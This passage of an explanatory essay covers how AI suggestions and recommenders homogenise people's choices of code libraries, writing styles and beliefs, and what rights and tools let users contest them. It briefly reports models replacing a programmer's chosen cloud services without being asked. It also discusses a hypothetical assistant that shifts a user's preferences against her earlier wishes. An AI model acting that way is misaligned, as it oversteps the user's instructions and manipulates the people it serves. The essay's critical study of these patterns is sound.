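But people also disagree about what the pattern should be. Twist and colleagues list several benefits of standardising on well-known tools, including more reliable code and better compatibility. With an even split, a programmer who changes jobs is more likely to have to learn a new library, and volunteers have to maintain two sets of documentation. An even split isn't obviously better than 74 to 26, and 95 to 5 might be fine for a tool that everyone has to share.

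The preference may also be weaker in everyday work than in these tests. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by AI agents. The agents used a surprisingly diverse set of libraries and added a new one to the project in only 1.3% of cases. They were presumably working mostly with libraries somebody had already chosen, so a model's preferences probably matter most when a project begins.

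Sometimes, when there is no other standard, a model's tendency can be judged against the programmer's own choice. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites research in which models favoured certain cloud companies and replaced the services in existing code without being asked. A programmer who had picked one company's service and got another's could reasonably call that an error, however good the replacement was.

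### Writing about Diwali

Writing styles raise the same problem, with more at stake for the people involved. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others had a GPT-4o autocomplete tool that suggested up to ten words at a time. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

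Indian and American texts were more alike when both groups used the tool. Their average similarity in meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers also trained a program to tell which country a writer came from. It correctly classified 90.6% of the texts written without the tool and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, when guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55%. The emails mentioned no national dishes or festivals, so the tool probably changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the increased similarity, because the tool reduced errors about equally in both groups.

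Indians who used the tool moved closer to the way Americans write unaided, and Americans who used it moved about half as far towards unaided Indian writing. The Indians may have moved further partly because they accepted more suggested text, which made up 53% of their writing and 42% of the Americans'.

One participant who wrote about Diwali without the tool described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who used the tool, mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and "a time filled with happiness and warmth". A participant writing about biryani without the tool explained that they cook it in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and serve it with lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who used the tool, praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

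Nothing in the assisted texts is false, and a reader who has never heard of Diwali might find them easier to follow. It would hardly matter if one Indian writer in a thousand described the festival this way, but if most of them do, readers learn less about what people do at Diwali, and a model trained on the texts sees fewer examples of nutmeg and date chutney. Agarwal and colleagues did not retrain a model, so their experiment shows only the first step of that loop.

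They also looked for changes in what people chose to write about. No Indian participant picked sushi as a favourite food without the tool, and three did with it. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without the tool and 44% with it. The researchers say these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. If the tool did change someone's favourite food, it would be hard to say what was wrong with that, because the person may now sincerely prefer sushi.

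### Judging by preferences that have changed

Without an agreed standard, one could ask each person what they want, but this works only if the answer doesn't depend on the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when it does. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her earlier request or her current one.

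The problem is worse if the assistant caused the change. Suppose it has learned that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about their health than when it keeps encouraging them to eat well. It soothes Alice, who then eats what she likes and is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

Carroll and colleagues express this mathematically by letting the score a person gives an event depend on their current state of mind. In their simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. Showing him nothing scores 0, while showing him three theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert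 him. Other ways of counting his preferences lead to different conclusions about whether it should.

| Preferences that count | Should the system show Bob conspiracy theories? |
|---|---|
| Those he has at the start | No, never |
| Those he has at each moment | Yes, if it continues for at least three rounds |
| Those he has at the end | Yes, even for a single round |
| Those he would have on reflection | It depends on what he would then want, which somebody has to decide |

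Most people would side with the original Bob. But suppose the system instead shows mathematics lectures to someone who finds the first one painful and then grows to love the subject. The scores could be identical, yet most people would now side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that their formal model alone may not identify the right standard, because the same pattern of influence can seem sinister in one story and welcome in another. A log of clicks or ratings contains even less information than their model.

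Always siding with the earlier self doesn't work either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that respects this ambition will push him into a life he turns out to hate, and then keep him there.

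Retraining does not necessarily help. If a developer asks the converted Bob what he prefers, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories, and the updated model will supply them. Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, where most participants called a one-sided writing assistant balanced. By the time they judged the assistant, it had already had the chance to change their opinions.

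Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious one permits an influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. This protects Bob, but it would also rule out the mathematics lectures if the person objected to them before coming to enjoy them. It also requires knowing what people would be like without the system, which is hard to find out once nearly everyone uses one. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because parents, teachers and friends influence each other in acceptable ways without having solved the problem.

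### The case for being influenced

If other people's influence is acceptable, an algorithm's might be too. Brown (2026) points out in *Recommended Selves* that people have always relied on recommendations for what to read, what to study, where to work and whom to date, and that the resulting choices make them who they are. On this view, no one has ever had uninfluenced preferences that could serve as the standard, and anyone who objects to algorithms for shaping people's tastes would also have to object to friends and travel guides.

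Shared habits also save effort. "Look forward to seeing you" is a useful way to end an email partly because everybody knows it. The writer doesn't have to think about it, and the reader won't wonder what it means. A fresher phrase could be worse for both of them. Using a programming library that a new colleague already knows saves effort in the same way.

Brown argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves. The journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and that Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist, and she came to realise that she was bisexual. Her friends might not have told her, since they knew only what she showed them. The philosopher Casey Doyle has objected that people who defer to an algorithm about what they feel give up the job of making up their own minds. Brown replies that this applies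 only to people who accept the algorithm's suggestions without question. House treated the recommendations as a question that she had to answer herself.

The same process can mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her family, but the platform shows her these posts mainly because of where she lives. House could have been mistaken about her recommendations in the same way, because neither woman can find out why she sees the posts she does. Brown offers one real case and several imagined ones, which isn't enough to show whether experiences like House's are more common than experiences like Farah's.

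Brown proposes judging recommenders by whether people act on the desires they endorse on reflection. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette but wish they didn't. Current recommenders often do badly by this standard because they learn from what people do. In an experiment Brown cites, participants were offered a limit on their phone use that was hard to override, and 78% set one and kept it for weeks without being paid to. That is good evidence that many people wish they used their phones less. The standard is less helpful when the reflective desire itself came from the feed, as House's wish to explore her sexuality partly did. Brown also concedes that if House had controlled her feeds more tightly, she might never have seen the playlist.

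### Believing something because the model said it

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, are more worried about what happens when people don't ask the question. They define belief offloading as adopting a belief because of what an AI system said, reasoning or acting on it, and continuing to be guided by it later, in other situations.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. She keeps shopping there, and others, and eventually she herself, come to see her as a Waitrose sort of person. Months later, a friend mentions that most of their group shops at ALDI, which is cheaper. ALDI is the kind of shop she would have picked if she had thought about what mattered to her.

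If the chatbot had instead compared the two shops' prices, quality and distance, and she had then chosen one, Guingrich and colleagues would say that she had delegated the research and kept the decision. People who offload the belief itself may be unable to explain in their own terms why they hold it, and so have little basis for deciding whether to give it up. One belief can also lead to others, as when someone accepts a chatbot's view of which newspapers are reliable and then forms many opinions from reading them.

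Much of this also applies to beliefs people get from each other. Few people could defend everything they learned from their parents, and the newcomer might have gone to Waitrose because a neighbour recommended it. She may also have come to like it. If so, her present preferences count in favour of the suggestion and her earlier ones against it, as with Alice.

Guingrich and colleagues' argument about scale is stronger. A thousand newcomers who each ask a different neighbour will hear about many shops, but if they all ask the same chatbot, most may hear about Waitrose. The advice could be equally good in both cases, but with the chatbot, people come to agree without having discussed anything, and a change to one model could move them all in the same direction. As with Flask, each suggestion may be defensible while the pattern is not. This concern holds even though people have always taken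 advice, because their advisers used to differ more from one another.

This is still an argument about what could happen. Guingrich and colleagues present no data of their own and describe the size and direction of these effects as open empirical questions. They also ask whether anything measurable predicts which suggestions will become lasting beliefs. A record of accepted suggestions would not be enough to answer that, because it would show both House following up her playlist and the newcomer going back to Waitrose as successful recommendations.

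## What users lose when they cannot contest a suggestion, and what restores it

The newcomer to Cambridge who became a Waitrose shopper had no reason to complain, because the chatbot had answered her question and the shop was fine. If a bank's software had wrongly refused her a loan, she would have known as soon as the letter arrived.

When an institution refuses a person's request, the refusal has a date and an outcome she didn't want, and the institution has to reply to her. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), which reviews research on how people challenge AI systems, describes a model procedure for contesting a decision. The system makes a decision, and the person learns of it, learns that she can challenge it and receives an explanation. She can then object, and her objection starts a review. All of this requires a decision that she can point to. Suppose a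 chatbot recommends Waitrose to 70% of newcomers, although only 30% would pick it after comparing the shops. No single answer went wrong, and each person sees only the answer she received.

Letters also help people act together. In 2016, the Australian government fully automated a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that sent people debt notices for supposedly overpaid welfare. Many of the debts were wrong because the scheme relied on averaged income data. Everyone affected had a notice stating a sum, which they could compare and use as a basis for the class action that followed in 2019. Users receive no similar record when a model's suggestions lean one way.

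### Four things that go missing

To notice that her suggestions lean one way, a person needs something to compare them with, and she usually sees only her own. Platforms' explanations don't reliably solve this problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the reasons TikTok gives for showing a video. For some test accounts, the app explained 34% of videos with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An explanation like that would not have helped Farah, the woman in Brown's example who misread her feed as a verdict on her own behaviour.

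Even users who disagree with a suggestion may leave no record of their disagreement. On YouTube in 2022, rejecting a recommendation took at least two clicks. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gave volunteers a browser extension that added a one-click "Stop Recommending" button. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that volunteers with the button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 from volunteers who had only YouTube's own menus. A few very active participants made that difference statistically unreliable, but among participants with 50 or fewer submissions the rates were 50 and 23, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The button may have invited some careless clicks, but it seems that without it, about half the objections people were willing to make never reached YouTube.

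People also lose the alternatives that a system never shows them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a YouTube user whose feed consisted largely of classic rock and guitar videos. The user also wanted videos about producing electronic music but doubted that any would appear unprompted, and they began to appear only after the user asked for them through a research tool. YouTube could hardly have learned of this interest from clicks on videos it wasn't showing, which is the problem that exploration is meant to solve. This user at least knew what to ask for, whereas a reader who has only ever seen biryani described as rich and flavourful won't ask about date chutney.

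Finally, users lose anyone who has to answer their objections. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a volunteer who, in December 2021, removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their watch history because they didn't want to see it again. YouTube kept recommending similar videos, about people who had eaten silica gel or drunk a lava lamp, and within three months it had recommended the cookie dough video again. The volunteer could press more buttons, but had nobody to ask why the first one hadn't worked. An objection of this kind is one more signal for the recommender, and the company decides how much weight to give it.

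### What the buttons do

Mozilla's audit is the largest independent test of whether such signals work. It drew on 22,722 volunteers who had installed the extension. Mozilla randomly assigned participants in the main experiment to groups that all saw the same "Stop Recommending" button. In each of four groups, the button sent YouTube a different one of the platform's own feedback signals, while in the control group it sent nothing. Research assistants then judged whether the videos were too similar in about 40,000 pairs, each made up of a rejected video and a later recommendation.

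| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

In the control group, about 23 of every 1,000 recommendations were unwanted in this sense. If the percentages in the table carry over, blocking the channel would reduce that to about 13, and pressing "Not interested" would reduce it to about 20. Most recommendations did not resemble anything the volunteers had rejected, but anyone who pressed "Not interested" would have had trouble noticing any effect.

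YouTube rejected the findings. In a statement quoted by The Independent, it said that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since this could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had ignored how its systems work. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports a more specific objection, that the tools block a particular video or channel and were never meant to block a topic.

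YouTube's defence has some merit. In one of Mozilla's examples, a person rejected a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau, and Mozilla counted a later Fox News clip about transgender people as a bad recommendation. The person might have disliked the presenter, the channel or just that clip. But the control for blocking a channel also fell short of YouTube's own description. Among people who had told YouTube not to recommend a channel, about 0.1% of later recommendations still came from it, when none should have. In the control group, about 0.4% came from the same channel as the rejected video. Some people who used the control may have gone back to the channel on their own, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case. YouTube's defence also confirms that viewers had no button for requesting less of a topic.

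Tests with automated accounts have found much stronger effects. De Boer reports in *How To Trick The YouTube Algorithm Into Serving You Better Content* that "Not interested" removed 88% of unwanted content in controlled tests on YouTube. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They had an automated account watch cooking videos until TikTok recommended many of them, then copied its viewing history to new accounts so that they could compare different responses from the same starting point. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of recommendations for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not interested", about as few as for accounts with no history.

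The automated TikTok accounts rejected every cooking video in a run of 200 videos and expressed no other preferences. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they chose to and otherwise used YouTube as usual, so some of them probably kept watching videos similar to those they had rejected. Mozilla's figures are therefore a better guide to what people get from these buttons, while the TikTok figures indicate what an unusually determined person could get.

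Many people never try to contest a recommendation. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, and 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. Most of those who knew about it had used it on unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. On TikTok, users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the equivalent.

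Kaplan and colleagues also had some accounts reject cooking, fitness or sports betting videos for a while and then start watching them again. In 11 of 15 runs where these accounts had earlier only skipped the videos, TikTok showed them reliably more such videos than it showed accounts that kept rejecting them. Where they had used the button, this happened in 5 of 15 runs. With cooking videos, showing more of them again looks like a reasonable response to a change of mind. But a person who is trying to stop gambling may want TikTok to keep following her earlier instruction after one bad evening, and the button gives her no way to ask for that.

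### A feed that asks

Compass, the tool that found the electronic music videos, is meant to address people's tendency to forget about controls. It is a browser extension for Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. Users describe in ordinary words what they want more or less of, such as scientific fun facts or video game clips. While they scroll, the extension occasionally asks whether a borderline video fits one of these preferences, summarises what they have been watching and proposes new preferences.

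The extension then influences YouTube's recommender from outside. If fewer than 6% of the videos in her feed over the past 48 hours match something she wants more of, it searches for matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab. If the recommendations are slow to change, it inserts matching videos into her feed directly. It also removes unwanted videos from the feed before she reaches them.

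Barua and colleagues tested this with 15 people over ten days. Eight had the full version, and seven had a version that made them open a separate page to revise their preferences or adjust the feed again. With the full version, videos that matched what people wanted more of made up 49% of the feed and 59% of viewing time, compared with 20% and 21% with the other version. Users of the full version revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the other seven made one revision between them. One of the seven forgot that the tool existed. The groups did not differ measurably in the variety of videos or the amount of unwanted content.

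This study was small, and its participants were mostly young people recruited through the researchers' personal contacts. The full version was also bound to do well on wanted content because it added some of that content itself. The study is still fair evidence that people mostly won't use a control they have to look for.

Compass restores some of what users lose, but only on their side. YouTube receives invented views and likes, much like the Blink-182 fan's strategic clicks, and still has no record that the user objected to anything. The extension also suggests preferences in the feed, where participants added 18 of their 80, and a language model writes the description of what each preference covers. Any bias in that model could influence what people conclude they want on reflection. Participants also tended to write preferences about topics on the screen at the time, and seldom about how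 varied their feed was or how compulsively they watched it.

### Switching personalisation off

Instead of training a feed, a user can try to turn off its personalisation. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives her a right to do this on the largest platforms. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as her interests. Article 27 also covers smaller platforms. It requires platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions, and to make any settings for changing those criteria easy to reach. But *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) points out that Article 27 doesn't require platforms to offer such settings. The DSA has applied to most platforms in the EU, other than micro and small enterprises,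 since February 2024, according to the European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026).

*Contesting personalized recommender systems* also reports a survey of how many people would use the right. In late 2022, its researchers asked 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US what kind of social media feed they would choose. About 56% picked one of two personalised feeds, 19% picked an unpersonalised one and 25% didn't know. People were more likely to opt out if they knew more about how algorithms select content, worried about their privacy or already disliked recommendations. Believing social media is harmful made no reliable difference.

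The real figure could be lower, because these are stated intentions. It could also be higher, because the survey described the unpersonalised feed as presenting content at random, which hardly anyone would find attractive. In the experiment on X, 24% of participants had already been using the chronological feed, though the participants were not a representative sample of X's users.

A feed without profiling can still strongly favour some items. A platform can comply with Article 38 by showing everyone the most popular ones, which can make people's choices more alike than personalised lists do, as in Spotify's podcast experiment. Opting out also doesn't undo the algorithm's earlier influence, such as on which accounts X users followed while it was on.

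The right is also of little use if people can't find the setting. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the unprofiled feed hard to find and impossible to set permanently. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. Meta appealed but made the required changes for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026).

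Outside auditors are supposed to catch such problems every year. Solarova and colleagues read the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing a setting and concluded that the user's choice influenced them, but did not report by how much. A setting that replaced only one video in a hundred would pass a test for any influence. Meta's auditors confirmed that users could easily find the option to choose a different recommender, which is hard to reconcile with the later judgment in Amsterdam. TikTok's auditors could not establish whether its settings had worked throughout the period. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while the other platforms received positive ones.

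The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has so far pressed them more on their design than on compliance with these two articles. In December 2025 it issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) records a breach of Article 25, which bans deceptive interfaces. Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* reports that in February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender affect users' wellbeing. The Commission wants changes to the recommender itself, and TikTok has signalled that it will challenge the findings, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission finds platform's addictive design breaches DSA*. Changing a recommender would affect every user, including the many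 who never open the settings. Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, suggests that the Commission's burst of activity in July 2026 may be a turning point.

### Rights designed for decisions

European law gives people stronger rights when a system makes a decision about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them in some cases, for example when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

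Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. People have this right if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a human makes the final decision. The Act as passed in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which Article 86 depends, so the right may take effect later.

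Most of the suggestions that people meet in a day fall outside both articles.

| What the system does | Which of these rights usually apply |
|---|---|
| Refuses a loan with no human involved | Human review and a chance to contest (GDPR, Article 22); an explanation (AI Act, Article 86, once in force) |
| Ranks videos on a very large platform | The main criteria (DSA, Article 27); a feed without profiling (DSA, Article 38) |
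| Ranks videos on a medium-sized platform | The main criteria (DSA, Article 27) |
| Finishes a sentence in an email | None |
| Picks a programming library | None |
| Recommends a supermarket in a chat | None |

A person who accepts a suggested phrase in an email makes the decision herself, and a single phrase has no significant effect on her. A suggestion is closer to a decision in the legal sense when somebody else acts on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A patient whose doctors follow a survival forecast might be able to make a similar argument, but a writer cannot make it about autocomplete suggestions she accepts herself, even if she accepts many.

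The DSA provides a complaints procedure for decisions about content, such as the removal of a post, but not for a lean in a user's feed. Even for content decisions, PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* reports the Commission's preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain why they disagreed.

A formal right may not be enough either. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to visitors. Each read a fictional letter from their city accusing them of renting illegally. The scenario was based on an AI system that Amsterdam had designed to prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals but had not deployed. The letter warned of a penalty of up to €21,750, gave them six weeks to object by phone, and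 included a case number for looking up how the system worked. Participants then saw which facts had raised their risk score, including the street and whether the person who reported them was anonymous.

Although the participants had a notice, reasons, a deadline and an office to call, they still wanted to talk to officials to make sense of the information, and to get help with their objection from the authority and from other people in the same position. They also wanted to know who was responsible for each part of the process, including the choices that officials and developers had made before anybody received a letter. The case was hypothetical and the sample small. But a third of the participants knew a lot about AI, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't fully explain why they wanted help.

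Giving users six weeks to object to an everyday suggestion like "Look forward to seeing you" would be absurd. The procedure's notice, reasons and responsible office could sensibly apply to patterns across suggestions, such as a model starting nine out of ten web servers with Flask. A company could publish figures like that for each new version of a model and name someone to respond to objections. None of the rights in the table requires companies to do this.

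### Ignoring it, leaving, and what one person can change

Companies can reply that nobody has to accept a suggestion, and that users who dislike a product can stop using it. That freedom works well against faults people can see. When some of Copilot's users complained that it interrupted them too often, GitHub made it suggest less. A driver who distrusts the navigation app can take another road without penalty. A rule that made every suggestion contestable could also make useful products slower and more irritating.

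People who don't notice a model's tendency have no reason to ignore its suggestions, and in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, neither refusing the text nor reading a warning protected writers from its influence. A company also learns little when someone cancels a subscription, because she rarely says which tendency drove her away, and the model continues to learn from those who stay. Moving to a competitor may not help either. A programmer tired of seeing Flask would have found much the same preference in all eight language models that Twist and colleagues tested.

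A more fundamental objection is that individual controls cannot correct a collective drift. In the earlier example, the model's suggestions raised Flask's share of new projects from 50% to 74%. Suppose a fifth of all programmers, about the share who would opt out in the six-country survey, switch the suggestions off and split evenly between Flask and FastAPI. Flask's share falls only to about 69% (0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 50). The programmers who opted out have made their own choice, but they still face nearly the same imbalance in tutorials, colleagues and bug reports.

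Opting out can achieve more if the model retrains on everyone's choices, because a minority can then stop a drift that is only just sustaining itself. Under one of the rules in the section on mathematical models, a small lead grows if the adoption rate is above 50%. If the rate is 60% and a random fifth of people opt out, it falls to 48%, and the lead slowly fades for everyone, including those who didn't opt out.

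But the people who opt out are unlikely to be a random fifth. In the survey, those who said they would opt out knew more about algorithms and liked recommendations less, so many of them probably ignore suggestions already. If all of them do, the adoption rate stays at 60% after they opt out, and the lead keeps growing. Making it easier to opt out improves the collective result most if it reaches people who usually accept suggestions.

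Someone also has to detect the drift, which no user can do from her own screen. Researchers can do it by running many accounts and comparing what each receives. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) audits whether YouTube prioritises "colonial content", a term from the paper's title. The researchers set up automated browsers with Kyrgyz as the preferred language, ran them on machines in Kyrgyzstan and recorded what YouTube offered on the homepage, in search results, through autoplay and in the sidebar. They used each account only once so earlier viewing could not affect the next result. A Kyrgyz speaker who suspected her feed was skewed could compare it with their results.

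Older automated accounts follow fixed rules, such as watching every video on a topic, which limits how many kinds of user they can imitate. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes accounts run by language models, which can imitate a wider range of users and don't depend on who volunteers for a study. Like the artificial shoppers, though, these accounts may behave more alike than the people they imitate, so an audit could miss what happens to unusual users.

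An audit of this kind lets people make the comparison again and may reveal options that a system rarely shows, but it can't decide what the pattern should be. Auditors can measure the results of patrols or hospital forecasts against crime or survival, but people have to argue about the right pattern for festivals, supermarkets and programming libraries. *Empire Amplifier* involved the affected community in the audit so that they could take part in that argument. Its title includes both "uncovering and contesting", but the contesting depends on YouTube, which has no duty to reply to the Kyrgyz speakers who might complain.
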